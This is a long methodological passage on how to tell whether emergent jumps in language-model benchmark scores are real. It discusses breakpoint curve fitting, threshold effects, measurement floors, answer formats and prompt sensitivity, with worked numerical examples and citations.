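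Caballero and colleagues tested the formula mainly by extrapolation. It gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks, while none of the four older formulas was best on more than 14% of either set. This is good evidence that the formula is useful, but a fitted break is not evidence of a new mechanism. They count every curve with at least one break as emergent, which includes nearly every curve they plotted. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve. It has six constants with one break and three more for each further break, so a version with two breaks would have nine constants, more than the number of GPT-3 models.

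Their sharpest example also shows how much data can be needed to predict a curve beyond a break. They trained small networks on four-digit addition, with over 1,000 seeds at each training-set size, and found a break at about 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed results up to about 415 examples, almost exactly where the break begins. They also found that results generally vary more between seeds when model size is scaled than when training-set size is. Seven GPT-3 models were enough to predict the eighth on some tasks, but many others would have needed considerably more models.

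Davies's problem applies here too, because if c₁ is zero there is no break, and d and f have no meaning. The best-fitting f can also look more certain than it is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods give only a single best estimate, and proposes a Bayesian alternative. If the plausible values of f ran from 0.05 to 1, the data would be compatible with both a corner and a slow bend.

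### A rule stated in advance

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, gives an example of an explicit rule for choosing between a gradual and an abrupt change. The horizontal axis is depth within a network rather than scale. Rahbar trained a probe on the internal activity at each layer and recorded how accurately it could read off a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. He then compared a straight line, an S-shaped curve and a sudden step. The S-curve was

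accuracy = low + (high − low) × logistic(β × (layer − midpoint))

which takes about 4.4/β layers to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. Under the rule, the step has to beat the S-curve by at least 4 points of AICc. Otherwise, the result counts as consistent with both.

The rule has a sensible default, because it doesn't treat a narrow win as proof of a step. But it has a flaw that a calculation could have revealed before the experiment. A step is simply an S-curve with an extremely large β, so the S-curve can always fit at least as well. The step can win only because it has one parameter fewer. With n layers measured and one parameter counted for the noise, its greatest possible advantage is

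2 + 60/(n − 6) − 40/(n − 5)

For a network with 24 layers, that is about 3.2 points, so the step could never win by 4 points, even if accuracy jumped from its lowest to its highest value in one layer. Ten of the twelve networks in the study had at least 24 layers. In the smallest network, with six layers, the small-sample correction would instead give the step a large advantage by default.

In practice, 23% of the S-curve fits reached the maximum steepness that Rahbar allowed. He attributes these fits to extremely abrupt transitions and to noisy curves near chance. The rule could not tell the two apart in the deeper networks.

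One remedy is to require the S-curve to have a minimum width, for example a rise spread over at least three layers, so that it cannot imitate a step. A scaling study could do the same by setting a minimum value of f for the smooth model. Simulating data from each rival model before the real test would show whether the rule can produce every verdict, and how often it produces the wrong one.

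## When the data cannot tell the explanations apart

Even a well-designed rule for choosing between statistical models fails if the models predict the same scores. This is usually the case when accuracy is the only measurement, because a researcher can describe any rising curve either as steady progress under a suitable observation rule or as a break in the latent score.

### One curve, two descriptions

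Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, have the accuracies in this table.

| Model | Accuracy | Latent score if progress is steady | Latent score if the rule is logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 | −2.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 5 | 2.9 |

If the latent score rises steadily, the jump comes entirely from the observation rule, which turns a score of 3 into 5% accuracy and a score of 4 into 60%. If the rule is logistic, the latent score rises by less than 1 in each of the first two steps and then by 3.3 and 2.5, which looks like a break. Both descriptions reproduce the five accuracies exactly.

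The same construction works for every curve that only rises. Let A(x) be the accuracy at log scale x. For a steady latent score z = a + bx, with b positive, the rule

g(z) = A((z − a) / b)

gives back A(x). For any other rising rule h that covers the same range, the latent score h⁻¹(A(x)) also gives back A(x), and it will usually bend somewhere. Accuracy alone therefore never separates the threshold model from the breakpoint model, however many AI models and questions the researcher adds.

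The steady description is plausible because, under greedy decoding, the observation rule depends on how difficulty is spread across the items, and a test can have any spread. A few easy questions and a large block of similar harder ones would produce the accuracies in the table.

This freedom makes some claims about emergence impossible to refute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) accept that a flattening loss curve would refute the claim that loss falls as a power of compute, but they argue that nothing could refute the claim that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. They want researchers to name the abilities in advance. They also doubt that current tests measure any underlying ability well, which would leave the latent score without a clear meaning.

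### What breaks the tie

A continuous metric on the same items can distinguish the explanations. For greedy decoding, the researcher calculates the margin of every item at every model size. If the threshold model is right, the mean margin rises steadily through the jump, and the measured spread of the margins predicts the accuracy curve without any free parameters. If the trend in the latent score has a break, the mean margin changes level or slope at the jump.

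If only scores are available, comparing several tasks that share one observation rule helps. A jump caused by the rule appears at the same accuracy on every task, which harder tasks reach at a larger model size. A jump caused by a change in the models appears at the same model size on every affected task, regardless of accuracy.

Suppose scores on two tasks both turn upwards at 13 billion parameters, where the models score 5% on one and 40% on the other. If both latent scores rise steadily, a shared rule for converting them into measured scores can't explain this, because the easier task passed 5% at a smaller size without turning upwards. This holds only if the two tasks have the same scoring and a similar spread of difficulty, since that spread is part of the rule.

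Psychologists have faced the same problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. The larger drop does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because the chance of recall may not change evenly with the quality of a memory. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of the curves, and equally fast or slower under the others.

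Comparisons between AI tasks have the same weakness. If a larger model raises accuracy from 1% to 10% on one task and from 50% to 90% on another, the increase is larger on the second task in percentage points (40 against 9) but larger on the first in log-odds (2.4 against 2.2). Loftus explains that only a crossover, such as the small model doing better on the first task and the large model doing better on the second, remains under every increasing transformation of the scores. Even a crossover is not evidence of a break, because two straight lines with different slopes can cross.

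Three tasks and three model sizes allow a stricter test, which measurement theorists call double cancellation. The table uses an example from Loftus, relabelled for AI models.

| | Small model | Middle model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Task B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Task C | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose the latent score is the model's ability plus the easiness of the task, and one rising rule turns it into accuracy. Then:

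1. The middle model on A (70%) beats the large model on B (65%), so A + middle > B + large.
2. The small model on B (45%) beats the middle model on C (35%), so B + small > C + middle.
3. Adding these and cancelling the shared terms gives A + small > C + large.

The small model should therefore do better on A than the large model does on C, but it scores 50% on A and the large model scores 55% on C. No single rule of any shape can fit these scores if there is only one ability and the difficulties are fixed.

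This failure still doesn't prove that a latent score broke. Suppose the latent scores rise in straight lines at different rates: 1, 2.2, 3.4 for task A; 0, 1, 2 for task B; and −1.7, −0.2, 1.3 for task C. These nine numbers have the same order as the nine accuracies, so a single increasing function could convert the latent scores into the accuracies. To find a break, the researcher needs results from more model sizes, which could show one task's latent score bending relative to the others.

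### What survives a change of vertical axis

Some features of a curve don't depend on the choice of vertical axis:

- **A true discontinuity** survives any continuous rising transformation, because two different values stay different.
- **A true kink**, where the slope changes from s₁ to s₂ at a single point, survives any smooth transformation with a positive slope. The transformation multiplies both slopes by the same positive number, so they still differ.
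- **Steepness** survives neither kind. Scores of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% jump by nine points at the last step, but their logarithms form a straight line.

Even a true discontinuity in accuracy could come from how answers are scored, because a hard pass mark can turn a smooth change into a jump. If every test item were identical, greedy accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% when the model began to score the correct answer above the best alternative, even if the margin between the two had risen smoothly.

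A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of scores, so the data cannot show a discontinuity or a kink. They show only how much the scores rose between two model sizes.

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, discuss this problem for tests that look for a jump at a cutoff. Economists use such tests, for instance, to compare the later performance of pupils who scored just below and just above the mark that decided who went to summer school. For any real jump, a steep enough continuous curve would produce almost the same data. A test that wrongly reports a jump at most 5% of the time when the curve is continuous can therefore detect a real jump at most 5% of the time, which makes it useless.

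The solution is to limit in advance how steep the curve can be. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs under Monotonicity* (2020) develops such a method for curves that only rise, using a stated maximum change per unit of the horizontal axis.

Whether the GPT-3 addition scores show a jump depends on that maximum. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.3 over 0.29 of a tenfold increase in size, a rate of about 8 per tenfold increase. If a researcher had ruled out rates above 4, a smooth rise could explain only half of the gain, and the rest would count as a jump. With a limit of 10, a smooth rise could explain all of it. The curve alone can't justify a limit of 4, even though the smaller models improved at a rate of only about 1.

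A badly chosen smooth curve can also create a false jump, and more data then makes that jump look more certain. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, demonstrated this with the wages of 170,693 American men aged 16 to 64. They invented a treatment that began at age 40 and had no effect. They drew random samples, fitted one straight line to the wages of men under 40 and another to the wages of men 40 and over, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the jump between the lines.

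| Men in the sample | Intervals that included the true value, zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 89% |
| 500 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0% |

Wages follow a curve over a working life, so the straight lines fitted on either side of 40 didn't meet there. A larger sample made the estimate of this false gap more precise. When the researchers used only men within five years of 40, where straight lines fit well, the intervals for the gap included zero about 94% to 96% of the time.

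A scaling study rarely has enough model sizes to narrow the range like this. Kolesár and Rothe recommend stating a maximum curvature and widening the interval to allow for it.

### Widely spaced sizes

Suppose one model scores 2% and another, ten times larger, scores 98%. A steep logistic curve passes through both points and reaches 50% at 3.2 times the smaller model's size. A sudden jump from 2% to 98% at any size between the two fits equally well.

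Adding test questions barely helps to tell the explanations apart, because it makes each score more precise without showing what happens between the two model sizes. Going from 200 questions to 20,000 cuts the standard error of each score from about one percentage point to 0.1 points.

Testing one intermediate model, 3.2 times the size of the smaller one, would help distinguish the two explanations. The logistic curve predicts a score of 50%, while the step predicts either 2% or 98%. Fifty questions would be enough, because the standard error at 50% would be only seven points.

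If the intermediate model scores 2%, that logistic curve is wrong, but a steeper one could still rise between the intermediate size and the largest. Each further model at the midpoint of the remaining gap, on a log scale, narrows the gap from a factor of 10 to 3.2, then 1.8, then 1.3. These models can show that the rise happens within a roughly 1.3-fold increase in size, but no number of models can show that it is instantaneous.

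Running several seeds at the intermediate size would also test whether chance produced the jump. If it did, some runs would score near 2% and others near 98%. If each run had a 50% chance of success, ten runs would all agree only 0.2% of the time, so ten scores all near 2% or all near 98% would be good evidence against an even split.

### Scores of zero

A flat line at zero contains very little information about the latent score. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would get all of 200 questions wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.985^200 ≈ 0.05. Three small models that each score 0 out of 200 could have true rates of 0.001%, 0.03% and 0.9%, a thirtyfold improvement at every step, or there could be no improvement at all. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 3,000 questions without a single success.

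*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates without writing more questions. PassUntil samples answers to a question from the model until r of them are correct, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. The method stops at a maximum number of answers, such as 100,000, to limit computation.

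Researchers trained language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and detected success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. One task, often cited as an emergent ability, was to name a film from a string of emojis. The models' success rates rose steadily with size.

The researchers compared the rates with the formula

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

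where N is model size and c and α are positive constants. It follows from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match. If it holds, log(−log(success rate)) is a straight line when plotted against log N. It was close to straight for the emoji task, a programming test and a test about dates.

The prediction based on the models up to 1.5 billion parameters was that the largest model would solve 5.99% of the programming problems, and it did. For the emoji task, the prediction was 0.31% and the result was 0.26%. These results support smooth progress below the floor, although the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the one before it.

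Hu and colleagues then tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, the line curved upward as progress accelerated with model size. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so their success rates were still too low to measure.

They proved that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits overall performance, which slows progress. They suggest instead that a model contains two circuits for the task and that the better one determines the result. On their axes, each circuit gives a straight line, and the switch between them makes a corner, as in the breakpoint model.

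A smoothed version of this formula fitted the curves better than a single line, but it has more parameters. The researchers call their test of the idea superficial and say the true mechanism remains unknown. A gradual bend, unlike a kink, could also disappear if plotted on a different vertical axis.

PassUntil also works only on tasks where guessing scores zero, because on a four-option question the 25% from guessing would hide any small improvement. Because it measures success under random sampling, it can't directly show when greedy decoding will start to produce the right answer.

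### Good fits and small samples

Several formulas can fit even a large, precise data set equally well. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave five AI models 134 long tasks and tracked their scores over 12 hours of work. It plotted scores against working time rather than model size, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers fitted five formulas to the average scores, including those from some longer runs.

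| Formula | Constants | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 3 | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 3 | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 3 | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 3 | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 2 | 0.717 |

The results clearly favour an S-shaped curve over a straight line, but the four S-curves differ by at most 0.014 points. The researchers write that the choice among them "cannot rest on fit". They prefer the log-sigmoid because it implies a mechanism in which each solved part of a task helps to solve the remaining parts.

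They have some evidence for this mechanism. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. This counts against the idea that progress comes only from repeated independent attempts, which they associate with the Weibull curve. The result doesn't distinguish the log-sigmoid from the log-probit, and they reject the log-probit on theoretical grounds alone.

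The smooth averages also concealed abrupt changes. On individual tasks, scores often stayed flat for a long time and then leapt.

A single wrong answer can create a breaking point. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 models on chains of "if X then Y" rules. The chains doubled in length from 1 step to 128, with 20 trials at each length. A model's breaking point was the shortest length at which it scored below 95%, so a model passed with 19 correct answers and failed with 18.

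Three models got exactly 19 out of 20 right at the longest length. They counted as unbroken, but one more error would have given each a breaking point of 128. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 19 out of 20 is 76% to 99%, and the researchers warn against treating the cutoff as exact.

A model whose true accuracy is 98% at every length has about a 6% chance of failing at any one length, and a 39% chance of failing at one or more of the eight and so showing a false breaking point. If its true accuracy is 95% at every length, the chance of a false breaking point is 91%.

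The benchmark also provides an example of the floor problem. In another part of the test, the rules contradicted each other and the correct response was "Indeterminate". Five small models got 0 out of 40, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9%. Islam and colleagues gave two larger models 320 trials each. One had no successes, which puts its upper limit at about 1%, and the other succeeded once.

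### Which data would help

Different ties call for different measurements.

| Explanations to separate | Data to add | Results that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold effect or break in the latent score | Margins on the same items at every size | A steady rise through the jump favours a threshold; a change of level or slope favours a break |
| The same pair, when only scores are available | Several tasks with one scoring rule and a similar spread of difficulty | Jumps at the same accuracy favour a threshold; jumps at the same model size favour a break |
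| Sudden step or steep smooth rise | Models at intermediate sizes | Intermediate scores favour a smooth rise; otherwise the gap narrows but the tie remains |
| Gradual progress or chance between runs | Ten or more seeds at an intermediate size | Similar intermediate scores favour gradual progress; separate low and high groups favour chance |
| Late start or steady progress below the floor | Thousands of sampled answers from the small models | A constant success rate favours a late start; a rising one favours steady progress |
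| New mechanism or an old one that became more reliable | Ablations in models on both sides of the jump | A necessary computation found only above the jump favours a new mechanism; one found on both sides favours an old one |
| Real improvement or a changed test | New results for every model under one prompt and scoring rule | A jump that remains favours a real improvement; one that disappears favours a changed test |

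## Does the jump survive a different prompt, answer format or scoring rule?

A researcher can test a jump without training anything new by retesting the saved models with a different prompt, answer format or scoring rule. If a pass mark turned smooth progress into a jump, moving the pass mark should shift the jump to another scale or remove it. If the latent score itself changed abruptly at some scale, the jump should stay at that scale under every rule that measures the same ability.

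### Ability and readiness to answer

A score can also jump because a larger model answers more readily, even if it has no more knowledge than a smaller one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no judgements, separates knowledge from readiness to answer. Suppose a model has to judge whether statements are true. Its hit rate H is the share of true statements to which it answers yes, and its false-alarm rate F is the same share for false statements.

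The theory assumes that every statement produces some strength of evidence inside the model, and that the model says yes when this strength exceeds a cutoff. The strengths follow two bell curves of equal width, one for true statements and one for false ones. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves, so a high value means that the model rarely says yes.

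| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 16% | 2.3% | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Larger model | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

A test made up only of true statements would show a jump from 16% to 84% because the larger model says yes more readily, even though it is no better at telling true statements from false ones. Mixing in an equal number of false statements shrinks the jump, but accuracy still rises from 57% to 67% because the smaller model's cutoff for saying yes was further from the one that maximizes accuracy.

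The same arithmetic applies to a model that can reply "I don't know". Suppose two models would each get 40% of the questions right if they had to answer all of them. When allowed to abstain, the smaller one gives only 16% of its correct answers and 2.3% of its wrong ones, so it gets 6% of the questions right and about 1% wrong. The larger one gives 84% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, so it gets 34% right and 30% wrong. A researcher can tell this apart from a gain in knowledge by reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately, or by making every model answer every question.

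Refusals are harder to correct for, because a model trained to refuse may not answer even when pressed. If it answers 10% of the questions correctly and refuses 60%, it could know the answers to between 10% and 70% of them. Scoring only the questions it answered gives 25%, but that figure is right only if the refused questions are as hard for the model as the others. When two models have overlapping ranges, a jump between their scores may come entirely from refusals.

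Answer extraction involves a yes/no judgement too, this time by the scoring program. Here H is the share of correct replies that the program accepts, and F is the share of incorrect replies that it accepts. If A is the true accuracy,

reported accuracy = A × H + (1 − A) × F

Suppose two models both get half of the questions right and the program never accepts a wrong reply. If it recognises 20% of the smaller model's correct replies, which ramble, and 95% of the larger model's, the reported score rises from 10% to 47.5%. By reading a sample of replies from each model, a researcher can estimate H and F and solve for A:

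A = (reported accuracy − F) / (H − F)

A more lenient program raises H but may also raise F. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) accepted replies such as "Hmm, Paris" by searching for the correct answer inside the reply. This is reasonable for a reply of a few tokens, but in a long reply it would also accept a correct answer that the model mentioned and then rejected.

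### Tests that hide what small models can do

A test can require skills it isn't meant to measure, such as understanding an instruction. Psychologists call these requirements task demands, which can make young children fail tests of abilities they have. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands hold back small models more than large ones.

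The researchers tested 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks, using a demanding method and a simpler one for each. On two reasoning tasks, the demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the simpler one only required it to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, the demanding method was to ask the model a question, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the simpler one was to read the relevant probabilities directly from the model.

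The simpler method's advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant on three of the four tasks but weak or absent in the Pythia models. Hu and Frank also used two of the tasks to test ten copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in training. The simpler method revealed the ability earlier on both tasks.

Guessing may explain part of the trend in the reasoning results, because a model can guess correctly among given options but rarely when it has to write the answer. Suppose a model knows 1% of the answers and otherwise guesses among four options. It scores 1% when it writes and about 26% when it chooses, a difference of 3.5 in log-odds. A model that knows half the answers scores 50% and 62.5%, a difference of 0.5. The gap shrinks even though both models can write every answer they know.

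The other two tasks avoid this problem. Guessing earns 50% under both grammar methods, and the word-prediction task compares the probability of the same word under two prompts. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), so word prediction (p = 0.005) provides the strongest evidence that task demands hide more ability in small models than in large ones.

### Learning to answer multiple-choice questions

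The best-documented example of a jump produced by an answer format is on the exam MMLU. Researchers usually show the model four options labelled A to D and check which letter it assigns the highest probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that the model has to work out the answer and then match it to its letter, a skill called symbol binding. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each option.

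*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a standard for testing language models, compared the two formats during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424. With lettered options, the model's MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose and overtook its cloze score. But the cloze score was already above chance early in training, so the model had learned some of the material before the jump. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a much later jump for SmolLM2, which beat chance with lettered options only after 6 trillion tokens.

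Comparisons between models show the same pattern. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance with lettered options but above chance in the cloze format.

They recommend testing every model in both formats and reporting the better score. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can create a jump when the better format differs between one model and the next. On ARC-Challenge, the reported score rises from 54.2% for Llama 2 7B, in the cloze format, to 67.3% for Llama 2 13B, with lettered options. On a public leaderboard that used the cloze format for both models, the score rises from 53.1% to 59.4%. The change of format therefore seems to account for about half of the larger rise, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

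Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, moved the MMLU jump deliberately. They took models released before November 2023 and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c)

where r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the position of the break and α is the slope above it. The break came at about 10²² operations, the training compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They then fine-tuned every model on up to 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The break moved to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line without a break also fitted much better than before, explaining 95% of the variation in accuracy instead of 63%.

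Changing only the metric did not remove the jump. The Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities rather than a pass mark, still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations. The cloze format gave a smoother curve even with ordinary accuracy. The latent score behind the lettered test probably did change abruptly, but the change was largely in the skill of answering lettered questions rather than in knowledge of the subjects.

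This could also explain the tipping point that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but not why RACE, which has a similar format, showed none. The format probably also explains the two groups of MMLU runs that Zhao and colleagues found.

A researcher can measure symbol binding separately by asking multiple-choice questions that have lettered options and state their own answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" If scores on these questions jump at the same scale as MMLU scores, the format is a likely cause of both jumps.

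### The wrong options matter too

Even a model that handles the format well can have an unpredictable multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In an example from *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, at 20% each, but incorrectly if one wrong option has all 60%.

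One study followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the available options added up to 100% reduced that share to 40%. Converting the probabilities to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score didn't restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

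The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, as Wei and colleagues had already seen on three tasks. This makes sense because a better model learns which answers are plausible as well as which one is right. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

A smooth log-probability for the correct answer can therefore hide a break in the margin. This invented example shows how:

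| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Log-probability of the correct option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 2% | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| Large | 16% | 8% | −1.8 | +0.7 |

The log-probability rises by 1.4 at each step, which looks like steady progress towards a pass mark. The margin stays flat and then jumps, because the large model is the first to give the correct option a higher probability than any wrong option. Researchers need the margin for each question to find such a break, since they can't tell from average probabilities how many questions have a wrong option with a high probability.

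### Does prompt sensitivity change with size?

A prompt can create a break in the latent score only if its effect changes with scale, and recent studies disagree about whether it does. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity falls steadily with size within a series of models, and that it falls by a large amount when the prompt includes one solved example instead of none. *Promptception* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text and found that a model with 1 billion parameters was highly sensitive, while models with 8 and 38 billion parameters were about equally sensitive.

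Other results go in both directions. The Llama 2 figures come from an earlier study that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites. The other two rows come from *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested models on questions about images.

| Model series | Spread across prompts, smaller model | Spread across prompts, larger model |
|---|---|---|
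| Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 70B | 13.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 3, a smaller model and 27B | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points lower than with its best. The smaller Qwen model beat the larger one under some formats. A curve of score against model size measured with a single prompt could therefore show a large gain, no gain or a loss, depending on the prompt.

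Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the spread in percentage points. A prompt that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 1% to only 2.7%, but a score of 50% to 73%. Small models scoring near the floor can therefore seem insensitive to prompts, and can seem to become more sensitive as their scores improve. Comparing the spread in log-odds would reduce this problem.

Changing the answer format can shift a breakpoint much further than changing the wording. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 saved copies of the language model OLMo-3-7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, and adjusted the probabilities for guessing. The table shows when the model was first reliable on at least a quarter of the facts in each format.

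| Format | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 70,000 |
| Fill in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answer an open question | 85,000 |
| Choose the correct option | 99,000 |
| Choose the incorrect option | 868,000 |
| Judge a statement true or false | After the main training stage |

The model needed about twelve times as much training to pick out an incorrect option as to complete a sentence. Becoming competent in one format later than the other would explain part of this gap, so the researchers also checked individual facts. Even when the model got a fact right in one format and was competent in a second, it got that fact wrong in the second format 48% of the time.

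### Crossing prompts, formats and scorers

Changing one part of the test at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a prompt that helps only with lettered options. A crossed design tests the same saved models under every workable combination:

1. **Choose the conditions before looking at the scores.** Five prompts, three answer formats and two decoding settings give up to 30 sets of answers per model. Writing the prompts in advance prevents the researcher from tuning them on the largest model.
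2. **Save every reply and the probabilities of the options.** The researcher can then apply strict and lenient scorers to the same replies without running the models again.
3. **Estimate the position of the break under each condition.** The fit should allow for no break at all, and should use margins as well as accuracy.
4. **Compare the positions.** Resampling the questions and refitting every condition to the same sample gives an interval for the distance between two breaks. A lucky training run raises a model's score under every condition, so its effect mostly cancels in this comparison.
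5. **Separate the effects of scale and test.** The researcher estimates the average effect of size, the average effect of each prompt or format, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of the test changes with size.

Testing more prompts is usually a better use of computing time than testing more questions. Gu and colleagues limit most of their tests to about 1,000 questions because differences between prompts generally matter more than the precision gained by adding questions.

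If the jump is a threshold effect, we can predict how far a new prompt will move it. Suppose the mean margin rises by b logits for every tenfold increase in scale, and the new prompt adds m logits to every margin. The jump should then appear in models smaller by a factor of 10^(m/b), which is about 3.2 when b = 0.5 and m = 0.25. If the latent score really breaks, the break in the margins should stay at the same scale under the new prompt. Accuracy may still start to rise at a smaller scale, because the margins reach zero sooner, so accuracy alone isn't enough for step 3.

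To see how step 5 works, suppose a small and a large model have these scores.

| | Small model | Large model | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 10% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Cloze format | 40% | 85% | 2.1 |

The gain in log-odds is 1.4 smaller in the cloze format than with lettered options (calculated before rounding), so about 40% of the gain with lettered options depends on the format. In a standard analysis of variance on the log-odds, size accounts for 83% of the variation in the four scores, format for 12% and the interaction between them for 5%. So the interaction can account for a large part of a jump even when its share of the variance is small.

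Elhelo and colleagues used this kind of analysis with facts in place of model sizes. In the final model, facts explained 35% of the variance, formats explained 3%, and the interaction between them explained 23%. The remaining 39% came from the wording of the prompts. Hu and Frank provide a closer template for a study of scale, because their statistical model estimates the interaction between size and testing method and lets it vary between model families.

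The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | New prompt or format | New scorer, same replies | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold effect | The jump moves by about m/b | The jump moves or disappears | Rise steadily |
| Break in the latent score | The break in the margins stays at the same scale | The jump remains on a continuous metric | Change level or slope at that scale |
| A format that models learn late | The jump moves or disappears in an easier format | The jump remains | Break only in the harder format |
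| Greater readiness to answer | The jump disappears when every model must answer | Wrong answers rise along with correct ones | Show no break when every model must answer |
| Chance between runs | The same models stand out under most prompts | The same models stand out | Break at different sizes with new seeds |

The gaps in size between the models limit what the comparison can show. The MMLU break moved by a factor of about 17, which is about four steps in a suite where each model is twice the size of the last. GPT-3's two largest models differ thirteenfold in size, so a break could move tenfold between them without the researcher noticing. If the interval for the distance between two breaks includes both zero and the distance that the threshold model predicts, the result is undecided.

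### When a new test measures something else

A curve may be smoother because the test measures a different ability. The cloze format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it tends to favour short answers because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Researchers correct for this in several ways, which affects the scores. The format also understates what strong models know. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% with lettered options. A cloze curve could be smooth partly because the format misses what larger models have gained.

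Log-probability has a similar weakness, because a model can raise the probability of "Paris" just by learning that questions about capitals have cities as answers.

A new prompt or extra training can also supply the skill that the test is meant to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also moved the break on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, to smaller models, but they did this by fine-tuning on about 600,000 maths examples, which could have taught the models mathematics as well as the answer format. Berti and colleagues report that solved examples, instruction tuning and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning can all produce apparent emergence on multi-step tasks. A prompt that explains how to carry digits might move a jump in addition scores by teaching the procedure.

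One control is to use example prompts that help with the answer format but not the subject. For an addition test, the examples could show numbers being copied into the required format. If these examples move the jump as far as solved sums do, the small models could probably already add. If only solved sums move it, they may have taught the models to add or reminded them of what they had learned in training, and we can't tell which from the scores.

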